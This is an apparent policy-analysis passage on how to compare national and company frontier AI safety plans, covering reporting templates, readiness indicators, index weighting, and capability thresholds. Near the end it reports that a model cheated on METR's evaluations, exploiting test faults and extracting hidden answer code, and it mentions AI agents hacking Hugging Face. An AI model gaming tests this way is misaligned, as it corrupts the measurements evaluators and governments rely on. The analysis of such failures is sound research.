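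Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, examined the first 24 reports and found them hard to compare. The form had 39 questions, most of them open-ended, and no page limit, and the reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one concentrated on particular models, and ten did some of both. Many questions were phrased as "Does your organization do X?", which invited a general yes. Most respondents did not separate current practices from planned ones, and few gave figures such as error rates. A third of the reports relied heavily on links, sometimes in place of an answer, and a linked page can change after the report is published.

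The loose format had a purpose, since it let very different organisations take part. Bogen and colleagues also point out that companies may resist closer comparison if it would show that they are weaker than their competitors. Participants in an earlier University of Tokyo study objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports. Governments could have the same objection.

The OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026. The OECD's *HIROSHIMA AI PROCESS VOLUNTARY REPORTING FRAMEWORK V2.0* has 31 numbered questions in seven sections, many with follow-ups, and shows which ones are meant for model developers, application developers or organisations that use AI. The sections cover:

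- risk identification and evaluation
- risk management and information security
- public reporting on AI systems
- internal governance and incident management
- labelling of AI-generated content
- research and investment
- wider benefits to society

Many questions combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. For example, respondents state whether they receive incident reports from third parties, share them, do both or do neither. They then mark which groups can access the reporting channels, such as employees, regulators or the general public, and whether that access is permanent or depends on the case. Finally, they describe what they share. Organisations that use AI agents tick the controls they apply, such as a way for people to interrupt an agent, or tick "Not currently implemented", so that readers can tell a missing control from an unanswered question.

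By the time the new form launched, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, according to the OECD (2026). They included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, but also the Paris transport operator and a preparatory school. Anthropic, Google and Meta were not among them. Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September. These reports can show whether a common form works, but not how frontier developers behave as a group.

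The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published in November, concludes that version 2.0 makes comparison easier because readers can count how many organisations report a practice and read how each carries it out. For example, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents, and that 20 of those 26 have specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole system around the model, including the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach. With the first version, a researcher would have had to search dozens of pages of free text for such a count.

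But a count does not distinguish a thorough check from a superficial one, or show that either took place. Under the first version's rules, the OECD checked that each organisation was in an eligible country, had answered every question and had provided working links, but did not assess the content of the answers. Bogen and colleagues recommended that organisations state which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked, who the auditor was and what they found.

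Organisations can reuse some of the information they prepare for other rules. The French AI safety centre CeSIA compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, 80% of the questions cover matters that the EU also regulates, and 58% of those align strongly or partly with the EU requirements. About 46% of all the questions therefore align, so organisations still have a good deal of extra work even when two frameworks cover the same subject.

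### Choices in writing a common template

A government could submit one document, as in aviation, or fill in a questionnaire. In a document it can explain its priorities and how its measures depend on one another, but it can also leave out an awkward subject without anyone noticing, which is harder to do in a questionnaire. Experience with the Hiroshima framework favours a short questionnaire with fixed answers and room to explain them, plus a saved copy of every law or order a government cites. The secretariat could draft the answers from public documents and ask each government to correct them. Reviewers would then have an entry even for a country that declines to take part, although they would have to mark it as unconfirmed.

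Each answer also needs a status, such as in force, adopted but not yet in effect, voluntary, or proposed. Otherwise California's law, the Accord and Anthropic's draft bill could all appear under "incident reporting" or "evaluation" as if they were equally binding.

It is harder to decide whether the template should include developers' own promises. Excluding them would leave most of the testing that happens out of the American and British entries, but including them all would give governments credit for promises they neither made nor can enforce. One workable rule is to include a company's commitment only when the government has signed it, monitors it or can enforce it, and to record which of these applies. The Accord would qualify because the president signed it. A Chinese proposal by the AI company Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI would not qualify yet. It sorts models into those that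 are safe to publish in full, those that need a gradual release with access for vetted researchers, and those that must be reviewed before publication. The proposal would become part of China's plan if the Cyberspace Administration adopted it.

Some answers will be secret. The Hiroshima framework mostly avoids this problem by telling organisations to leave out confidential data, since the OECD publishes their responses. Governments could not leave out as much without making the exercise pointless, because their most sensitive tests are among the most important parts of their plans. The public entry could list each test, the risk it covers, who ran it and when, while only reviewers with security clearance see the results. A government should have to write "withheld" where it has something it won't show, and "none" where it has nothing. It could still write "withheld" to hide a gap, but reviewers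 could reduce that risk by asking whether a second government has seen the material.

The template also needs a timetable for updates. ICAO revises its global plan every three years, and the OECD invites organisations to update their Hiroshima reports annually. Both intervals are too long for frontier AI. By early October, a United States entry written in May 2026 would have been out of date, lacking the June order, the Accord, the new terminology and the task force. The task force is due to report within 120 days of its announcement, around the start of February 2027, and may change the plan again.

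Governments could complete the whole template once a year and, within a month, report any major change, such as a new law, a new responsible body or a different capability threshold. Reviewers would still need to compare all the plans as of a single date and finish soon after, because the plans could go out of date, as the G20's 2011 forecasts did.

### An illustrative template

Incident reporting shows how much detail each field needs. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven features that distinguish such systems:

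- the goal of the policy
- who submits and who receives reports
- which types of incident count
- whether harm must already have occurred
- how the authorities enforce the duty
- whether reporters can remain anonymous
- what happens after a report

Two governments could both tick "mandatory reporting" and still require different things. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The template should therefore ask whether a duty to report exists, which incidents it covers, and who must be told.

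The template below is an illustration, and no government or organisation uses it. The entry for the United States describes the position in early December 2026.

| Field | What the government enters | United States | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models and developers that the plan covers | Six companies under the Accord; frontier developers under California's law | Voluntary; state law in force |
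| Capability thresholds | Level of ability that triggers action, and the action | Large developers set and publish their own under California's law | State law in force |
| Evaluation | Who tests, when, and with what access | Government checks before release; outside auditors by the end of 2026 | Voluntary; auditors promised |
| Incident reporting | Which incidents count, who reports them, and to whom | No federal duty; critical safety incidents go to California authorities | State law in force |
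| Powers to stop deployment | Who can stop a model, and on what grounds | None under the Accord; Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge | Proposed |
| Resources | Yearly budget, staff and computing power, with the budget document | About $15 million a year for the main testing agency | Needs checking against the budget |
| Assumptions about other countries | What others must do for the plan to work | China will send warnings through the incident channel agreed in September | Reviewer's inference |

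Governments rarely write down their assumptions about other countries, so reviewers would often have to infer them, as in the American entry. A frontier AI plan may assume that a foreign regulator will share a test result, or that a foreign developer will agree to switch off a model, much as a G20 plan assumed an oil price. The secretariat should check each inferred assumption with the government that seems to rely on it, and then ask the other government whether it intends to do what the first one expects.

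## Choosing the indicators

Even after reviewers put every plan into a common template, they can't compare most of the answers, because the answers are in words. They need to convert the answers into shared indicators, and there are many to choose from. For incident reporting alone, they could record whether a law requires reports, how many reports the regulator received last year, or how many days a warning took to reach another government. A country could require reports by law and still be slow to warn other governments.

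### Rules, activities and results

An indicator can show that a rule exists, that an activity takes place, or that a government has achieved a result. Incident reporting could have one of each:

| Kind | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Developers have a legal duty to report serious incidents | The text of the law |
| Activity | The regulator investigated a reported incident in the past year | The regulator's published record |
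| Result | Foreign governments received a warning within seven days | Dated notices from both sides |

Indicators of rules are the easiest to collect because anyone can read a published law, but they measure only readiness. Indicators of activity reflect practice more closely but are harder to interpret. A regulator that receives fifty reports a year may oversee careless developers, or it may have persuaded careful ones to report every small fault.

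Results matter most, but serious incidents are rare, so a country may go years without one to measure. For many other results, reviewers would first have to measure what the models can do, which is also difficult. A result can also have several causes. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on how countries learn from their use of AI, gives the example of an institution that changes its AI supplier, either because it learned from a failure or just because its budget was cut. To tell the difference, a researcher needs records that connect evidence of a problem to a decision, and the decision to a change.

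### What makes an indicator usable

An indicator should measure what the reviewers mean to measure. Laws that mention AI are easy to count, but a simple count would give a rule about labelling AI-generated images the same weight as a duty to test models for dangerous abilities.

Two assessors working separately should also reach the same answer on each indicator. They would probably disagree about whether a country's oversight is "adequate", but rarely about whether its regulator has published a decision on a named AI product since January 2024. The IMF had this problem with the American debt target, which the United States met or missed depending on whether state and local borrowing counted.

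Governments will want to look good, so the easiest way to raise a score should be to do what the indicator is meant to measure. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) gives a government 2 points for AI legislation if it has indicated that it will legislate, 4 if legislation is pending, 6 if it has adopted a law, 8 for partial enforcement and 10 for full enforcement. An announcement therefore earns as much as moving from partial to full enforcement. Britain's unfulfilled promise to legislate would have earned 2 points as soon as it was made.

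Each indicator also requires data from every country under review. In *Who Can Change Course?*, the sources on China describe official mandates and priorities more fully than individual complaints that led to a correction. An indicator based on such complaints could make China look worse than it is, because researchers can't find the cases.

Few indicators do well on all of these points. The emergency team in the opening example needs to know how many days pass before foreign governments receive a warning. But reviewers would need dated records from both governments to measure this, and a developer could still misstate when it first noticed the incident. Whether a reporting law exists is much easier to establish, but much less useful to the team. Reviewers would do best to collect both indicators and show them separately, so that readers can see when warnings are slow despite a good law.

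### The World Internet Conference's readiness assessment

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) applies such indicators to frontier AI. The conference, a Beijing-based forum on internet policy, released the report in November. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese institutions. The wider list of contributors includes Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, but also the British Standards Institution and the safety organisation SaferAI. Other governments might suspect bias because China is in the sample. The report partly addresses that concern by printing the rule behind every score, so other researchers can apply the rules themselves.

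The sample has 24 countries. Thirteen are high-income, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and Singapore. Eight are upper-middle-income, including China and Brazil, and the other three are Egypt, Ethiopia and India. Assessors examined only civilian uses of AI. They assessed laws and institutions as they stood on 31 August 2026 and counted actions, such as an investigation or an emergency exercise, from the start of 2024. The American AI Responsibility Accord and the Paris Declaration came too late to be included.

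The framework has six dimensions, which contain 22 secondary indicators and 130 tertiary ones. Each tertiary indicator is a single fact that assessors mark "Yes" or "No", recording the document, its date, its publisher and the evidence. This makes even vague subjects manageable, including those that assessors could easily disagree about. For example, to assess a government's "willingness to govern", which is part of one secondary indicator, they check for things like a permanent body, a dedicated budget and an audit report on the government's own use of AI.

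Assessors then use the answers to place the country in one of five tiers, which run from S at the top through A, B and C to D. Each tier has conditions, and assessors work down from S until they reach a tier whose conditions the country meets. They don't add up points or apply weights, so a country can't make up for a missing condition by meeting many others. The World Internet Conference also doesn't score a country's dimensions, give countries total scores or rank them, though someone could still count each country's top tiers and publish a ranking.

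### Results by dimension

The report treats tiers S and A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements" and gives the share of assessments in those tiers. For example, the institutions dimension has four secondary indicators, so the 24 countries have 96 assessments in total, and 51% of those were in tier S or A.

| Dimension | Share in tier S or A | Most common arrangement | Least common arrangement |
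|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 countries) | Resources and capacity to carry out policy (7) |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Continuous monitoring of risks (16) | System registers, audits and detection of anomalies (6) |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border information exchange and exercises (7) |
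| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research and risk assessment (11) | Deployment controls (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about a third of countries) | Data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

Some of the weakest results were for the arrangements that matter most when one country depends on another. Only six of the 24 countries reached tier S or A for incident reporting, five for the ability to control or stop a deployment, and seven for exchanging risk information across borders and holding joint exercises.

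However, these counts partly reflect how demanding the conditions are. To reach tier A on standards, a country needs a national AI standard, which can be an international one adopted unchanged. It must also be a participating member of the main international committee on AI standards and have one supporting arrangement, such as a plan for future standards. To reach tier A on deployment controls, its authorities must have actually suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. For cross-border exchange, the country must have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario. A country can meet the conditions on standards through paperwork and membership, but the other two indicators require action. The gap between 16 countries and five therefore doesn't measure how much better governments are at standards than at stopping a dangerous model.

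The difference in conditions doesn't explain everything. For tier A, the indicator on resources requires a permanent body, binding rules for the government's own use of AI and one further arrangement, such as training for civil servants. Only seven countries reached that tier, even though it doesn't require enforcement.

Some of the evidence also concerns risks outside frontier AI safety. The World Internet Conference counts decisions by data-protection, consumer and competition authorities as regulatory action. Suspending a chatbot for mishandling personal data could therefore help a country score well on deployment controls, even if nobody in its government had the power to stop a model that was helping someone build a weapon. For a review of frontier AI safety plans, assessors would need to record why the authority acted and which models it can act against.

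### How one record changes a country's tier

The rule for incident reporting, which is indicator 3.2 in the framework, shows how much can depend on a single document. It has six yes-or-no facts:

- The country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents.
- A law or formal rule requires reports.
- The rules cover near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not.
- Institutions have a formal arrangement for passing on incident information or notifying the public.
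- Authorities have published a record of receiving, handling or reporting a specific AI incident since 2024.
- Officials have responded to an incident in the country that appears in a public database.

Suppose an invented country, Norland, has a reporting channel and a legal duty to report but has never published a record of an incident. It is in tier B. If its regulator then publishes one record of an incident that it handled, Norland moves up to tier A and joins the countries with "relatively stable arrangements". Other combinations give these results:

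| What Norland has | Tier |
|---|---|
| None of the six | D |
| One published record and nothing else | C |
| A channel only | B |
| A channel and a legal duty | B |
| A channel, a legal duty, coverage of near misses and an arrangement for passing on information | B |
| A channel, a legal duty and one published record | A |
| All four arrangements and one published record | S |

A country's tier depends heavily on its published record and very little on anything else. If Norland starts with only a web page for reports and spends two years passing a law, extending it to near misses and connecting its agencies, it stays in tier B throughout. Publishing one case then lifts it two tiers. With only 24 countries in the sample, three such jumps could raise the number with stable arrangements from six to nine, or from 25% to about 38%, without any change in the law.

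There is good reason to ask for a record, because a channel that nobody has used may not work, and the new US–China channel could stay empty because neither government is sure to have anything to send. But Norland may lack a record because developers are ignoring the law, because the regulator handles its cases in confidence, or because nothing has happened. *Who Can Change Course?* points out that an institution may be able to correct a failure even if no incident has yet required it to.

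The record is also a weak measure of quality. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident broadly enough to include property loss and infringements of people's rights, so a regulator's note about a minor fraud could count as much as a full investigation of an AI agent that broke into a bank. The date of a case makes little difference either. A case from January 2024 would still have supported tier A in August 2026, although the models had been changing for two and a half years.

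A drill would be a better test for countries that have had no serious incident. Norland's regulator could send an invented report through the channel and publish how long it took to reach each agency. The framework's emergency response indicator already allows an exercise in place of a real incident. Allowing the same for incident reporting would mean countries were no longer penalized for a year without a serious incident. A drill would also be harder to game than a published record, because a government that wanted the credit would have to run it and find out whether its channel worked.

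### Missing evidence and shared laws

In the World Internet Conference's assessment, "No" means that assessors found no evidence of an arrangement in the sources they searched, though one may still exist. Governments differ in how much they publish and how easy their websites are to search, which could explain part of the report's finding that high-income countries are better prepared than the rest. A country would also get no credit for secret arrangements, such as a security service testing foreign models every month without disclosing it.

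Rules also have to mention AI, so general laws on cybersecurity or data protection don't count. This keeps assessors from giving credit for every law about computers. But a country that requires its banks to report any break-in within 24 hours would still get a "No", even though that duty would apply to a break-in by an AI agent and might bring the first warning of one. Reviewers of national plans would have to include such laws wherever another country relies on them.

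Some other indexes estimate missing figures, which can give a country credit for something nobody has observed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* averages only the non-zero figures in one part of its score. Under that rule, a country with figures of 9, 9 and 0 would average 9, while one with 9, 9 and 1 would average 6.3. A compatibility review would do better to record "unknown" as a separate answer from "yes", "no" and "withheld", and then ask the government for the missing information.

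EU law creates another difficulty. Assessors counted directly applicable EU regulations separately for France, Germany and Italy, the three EU countries in the sample. This is fair for describing each country's law, but it means that one regulation can produce three positive answers, and one amendment could change the results for an eighth of the sample. The EU also has no entry of its own, although developers of the most capable models deal with the European Commission's AI Office under the AI Act. A reader who wanted to know where to send a warning might therefore look for three separate national systems.

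State and provincial rules can also count if assessors note where they apply. The United States could therefore score "Yes" on a legal duty to report incidents because of California's reporting law, even though no federal duty exists. Where EU and national law overlap, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* uses the higher of the two scores so that a member state doesn't get credit twice. A compatibility review would be clearer if it gave the EU its own entry and listed only the additional national powers under each member state. California's law could also have a separate entry.

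### What weighting does to the order of countries

Most government-level indexes combine their indicators into a single number. The OECD (2026) does this in its OECD.AI Index, which measures how its member countries are carrying out the organisation's recommendation on AI. Its 28 indicators fall under five components:

- investment in AI research and development
- an inclusive environment for AI, including infrastructure
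- governance and policy
- skills and preparation for changes in the labour market
- international cooperation

To combine such different things, statisticians fill in missing values, convert every indicator to the same scale, decide how much weight to give each one, and calculate a total. One common method of conversion gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100, and places the others in between, so a country's score can change because of what other countries do. If three countries spend 20, 50 and 120 million dollars on testing, the middle one scores 30. If the biggest spender then raises its budget to 220 million, the middle country's score falls to 15 even though its own spending hasn't changed. This kind of scale is unsuitable for setting a reference value, because reviewers need to know whether a country has enough testing capacity, and that doesn't depend on what the richest country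 spends.

The OECD says its index is not an absolute measure of how far countries have carried out the recommendation and is not intended as a ranking. It also warns readers to be careful when comparing years, because the indicators and data may change. The index covers only OECD members, so it leaves out China. It also measures something much broader than safety. A government could improve its score by paying for more research or training more programmers, neither of which would help it stop a dangerous model. The data are also old by the standards of frontier AI. *Who Can Change Course?*, published in June 2026, uses component scores for 2024.

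*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes an index with a wider reach and a focus on human rights. It has 37 ordinary indicators in five equally weighted dimensions, each of which draws on three "pillars". Government policy counts for 60% of the score, the involvement of civil society groups for 10%, and wider conditions such as the rule of law and cybersecurity for 30%. A 38th indicator lowers the final score for governments' own use of AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk. The main report, *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), cautions that the index doesn't capture every informal or undocumented initiative.

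Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of countries. Suppose three countries, P, Q and R, have the pillar scores below, and statisticians take a weighted average.

| Country | Policy | Civil society | Wider conditions | Total with 60/10/30 weights | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 40 | 50 | 67 | 56.7 |
| Q | 70 | 60 | 60 | 66 | 63.3 |
| R | 55 | 70 | 80 | 64 | 68.3 |

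The index's weights put P first and R last, and equal weights swap them, even though nothing in the countries has changed. The penalty could also change the order, since deducting four points from P would move it from first place to last under the index's weights. Adeleke and colleagues tested how sensitive their results are to such choices, as anyone building an index should. But the tests can't settle which weights are right, because that depends on what the user of the index cares about.

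Adjusting for population can also change how countries rank. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), which presents an expert-weighted Stanford index of countries' AI activity, shows smaller countries such as Singapore rising when the measures are per person. For testing capacity, neither totals nor per-person figures are obviously right. An institute needs enough staff to examine a frontier model regardless of its country's population.

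A single total can also hide weak safety policy, because it lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, and the safety indicators may be a small part of it. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, "safety and security" is one of four policy indicators in the dimension on trust and safety. If those four count equally, "safety and security" makes up 3% of the final score. A country that failed it completely could more than make up for that with a modest improvement elsewhere.

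The conditions in the World Internet Conference's assessment prevent this kind of compensation within an indicator, but they also cause the sudden jumps seen in Norland. For a compatibility review, the yes-or-no answers are more useful than the tiers or a total. If one government's plan depends on another having a reporting channel, its officials need to know whether the channel exists and how fast it works, which they can't learn from the other country's average.

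### High scores and incompatible plans

Even good indicators describe one country at a time. In the opening example, the warning came too late for the foreign emergency team, yet both countries could score well under the World Internet Conference's rules. The developer's home country has a legal duty to report, and it would be in tier A for incident reporting if it also had an official channel and one published case. The emergency team's country would be in tier A for emergency response if the team had a plan covering AI, an arrangement with other agencies and one completed exercise.

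Governments could reach tier S for cross-border exchange by signing an agreement to share information about AI risks, issuing a joint warning and taking part in a multinational exercise. Assessors would check whether the agreement exists but would have no reason to look for a deadline in it. The World Internet Conference recommends that governments agree on response deadlines and points of contact, but none of its 130 indicators records how quickly a warning has to arrive.

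Assessors would also miss the conflict over sending activity logs abroad unless they read the two laws together, because both countries could receive a "Yes" for requiring AI systems to keep logs.

A preliminary notice would let the emergency team act in time, but it would leave both countries in the same tiers as before.

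## Why frontier AI safety commitments are hard to measure

The World Internet Conference's indicators mostly describe governments, but much of what a national plan promises depends on companies. A government can require or negotiate tests, but the developer trains the model, runs most of the tests and holds the results. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to assess their models' risks, set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and publish a framework explaining what they would do at those thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

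Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. That leaves eight signatories without one, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the same count. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names only six companies that failed to publish. Two signatories are therefore unaccounted for, even though publication should be the easiest fact about these commitments to establish.

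### An indicator for each commitment

Five commitments by developers are common in company frameworks and national plans: to test models before release, act when a model reaches a capability threshold, keep model weights secure, report serious incidents, and be able to stop a model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The table lists one suggested indicator for each commitment.

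| Commitment | Candidate indicator | Who holds the data | What it would miss | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Days that outside evaluators had the final version before release | Developer and evaluators | Poor tests; use inside the company before release | Give evaluators plenty of time but little access |
| Act at a capability threshold | Days from the test result that crossed the threshold to the promised safeguards | Developer | Thresholds that are too high; abilities that the tests did not find | Rewrite the threshold, or test less thoroughly near it |
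| Keep weights secure | Result of a yearly break-in attempt by outside specialists | Developer and specialists | Dishonest employees; thefts that nobody noticed | Put the weakest systems off limits |
| Report serious incidents | Hours from discovery to the regulator's receipt of a notice | Developer and regulator | Incidents that nobody discovered | Give a late date for the discovery, or call the incident minor |
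| Be able to stop a model | Hours from an order to the last copy going offline in a drill | Developer and cloud companies | Stolen or published copies | Rehearse the drill on a small service |

The developer holds at least part of the data in every row. Reviewers would need to consult a second source wherever one exists, such as the outside evaluators' records or a cloud company's logs.

The security of model weights is especially hard to measure. A count of known thefts misses any that go undetected. An authorized break-in attempt is a better test, but a detailed report on it would help real attackers, so reviewers might learn only who made the attempt and whether it succeeded. Neither measure is useful for models whose weights the developer publishes, as Meta did with Llama-3.1 405B.

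Measurements of the ability to stop a model depend on which copies count. Suppose a developer can shut down its own servers in ten minutes, but a foreign cloud company that sells access to the same model needs two days to confirm that the order is genuine. The developer would report ten minutes, while a foreign hospital that wanted the model stopped would wait two days. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve company frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, but these conditions describe when a company would stop, not how fast it could.

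### Thresholds that fix no value

Reviewers need to know when a model reached a threshold to calculate how quickly its developer acted. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, but the companies define them differently. The table shows six companies' thresholds for help with biological and similar weapons, as METR recorded them in December 2025.

| Developer | Whom the model helps | How much help counts |
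|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | It "significantly" helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful" help with a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Groups with low to medium resources | More expected harm "at severe scale" than without generative AI |
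| Microsoft | An expert with a novel threat, or a science graduate with a known one | "Meaningful uplift" |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | It enables them to develop a weapon, for example through detailed advice |
| Magic | A malicious non-expert | They can make a viable pandemic agent |

"Significant" and "meaningful" have no numerical definition, so two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the same test result shows that a model has crossed the threshold. A model's measured effect also depends on the baseline. Suppose students with no laboratory experience complete 2 of 10 steps in a harmless practice procedure with the tools of 2021, 5 with the chatbots already on the market, and 6 with a new model. The new model adds four steps over the 2021 tools but only one over its competitors. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk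 relative to competitors, and they warn that this could lower standards across the industry.

The Seoul text is no more precise. Companies promise to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". Their thresholds mark the point at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". In its framework, Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold. A reviewer could confirm that Amazon had added a safeguard, but not that it had kept its promise, because the framework doesn't specify which safeguards would be enough.

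A company could state its maximum acceptable risk as a value. Stelling and colleagues suggest expressing it as, for example, economic damage from cyberattacks or deaths from a biological weapon. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would accept. The EU's Code of Practice goes further than the Seoul text by requiring signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

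Companies can remove even precise thresholds from their frameworks, which makes their commitments hard to measure. The draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final framework, released in August, omitted those thresholds, though this doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4. A reviewer who read only the final version would have no threshold to compare the model with. Reviewers should keep earlier versions of every framework and record what changed.

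### How researchers scored the Seoul frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions with equal weight:

- identifying risks
- analysing risks and deciding how much is acceptable
- reducing risks
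- governance, including who makes decisions and who checks them

The researchers gave each company one of seven possible scores, from 0% to 100%, on each criterion. For example, a company earned 25% if its framework "partially" addressed a criterion and 50% if it "moderately" addressed it. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One or two researchers made the first assessment, and two others checked that all companies had been treated the same way. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores.

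Scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted the best practice any competitor had put in writing for each criterion would score 54%, so an unrealistic standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. But the researchers acknowledge that the criteria are demanding for such a young industry.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little, because the line between "partially" and "moderately" is a matter of judgment. If all 65 criteria counted equally, scoring a company 50% instead of 25% on 13 of them would raise its total by five points, enough to lift xAI from 16% to 21%, ahead of Google DeepMind on 20%. The ranking also depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but if risk reduction counted twice as much as each of the other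 dimensions, Google DeepMind would lead by about 22% to 21%.

Other scorers disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta only 5%, and the FLI AI Safety Index rates Google DeepMind higher too. Stelling and colleagues explain that they assessed only the frameworks, while the others also considered evidence such as safety research and companies' reports on individual models. Meta's framework describes in more detail how a model could cause a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. The researchers also disclose a possible conflict of interest, because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%.

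Studies of other commitments produced much higher numbers. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies' public behaviour against eight promises they had made to the US government. OpenAI came first with 83%, and all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored at least 66%. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published an earlier comparison of six companies' policies with the British government's best practices, in which the highest score was 82%. The scorers used different standards and evidence, so OpenAI's 83% and 33% don't show that it kept its White House promises and neglected its Seoul ones, but a government could cite whichever percentage suited it.

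The scores also go out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. More importantly, a framework records only what a company says it will do. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed also judging how likely a company is to comply, which is more useful but requires evidence from outside the document.

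### Capability measurements that don't hold still

Whether a developer has to act depends on whether its model's capabilities reach a threshold. METR tests capabilities by giving models software tasks and estimating their time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time. Task length is how long the task would take a skilled person. The three estimates that METR (2026) published for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 differed because the model often cheated. It exploited faults in the test software or used methods the task prohibited, and in one case it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

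| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way an evaluator scores cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that would each take an expert 20 hours. It solves 6 honestly, cheats on 8 and fails 6. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on 30% of the tasks, so its time horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If the evaluator leaves out the 8 cheating attempts, it succeeds on 6 of 12, or 50%, and its time horizon is 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the time horizon is longer than 20 hours.

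Evaluators can count cheating as a failure because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task. They can also count it as a success, since the model may have been able to do the task honestly, and finding a way around the rules is itself a worrying ability. Excluding these attempts seems neutral, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

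METR considered none of the three numbers robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. It based that judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the outside check depended partly on the developer's own data.

The software that connects a model to a test can change the result almost as much. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out how unfamiliar environments behave. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model works with, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The lower score is better for comparing models because each one gets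 the same software, but the higher score may be more relevant to safety, since someone who wanted to misuse a model would choose the software that worked best.

Tests also become too easy. The best frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the foundation released it in March 2026, but the test was close to its limit within six months. METR has a similar problem with long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in its collection are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. G20 reviewers could compare a country's debt in 2010 and 2012 because debt meant the same thing in both years. Reviewers of AI plans would have to replace their tests frequently, and could compare results over time only by running the old and new tests on some of the same models.

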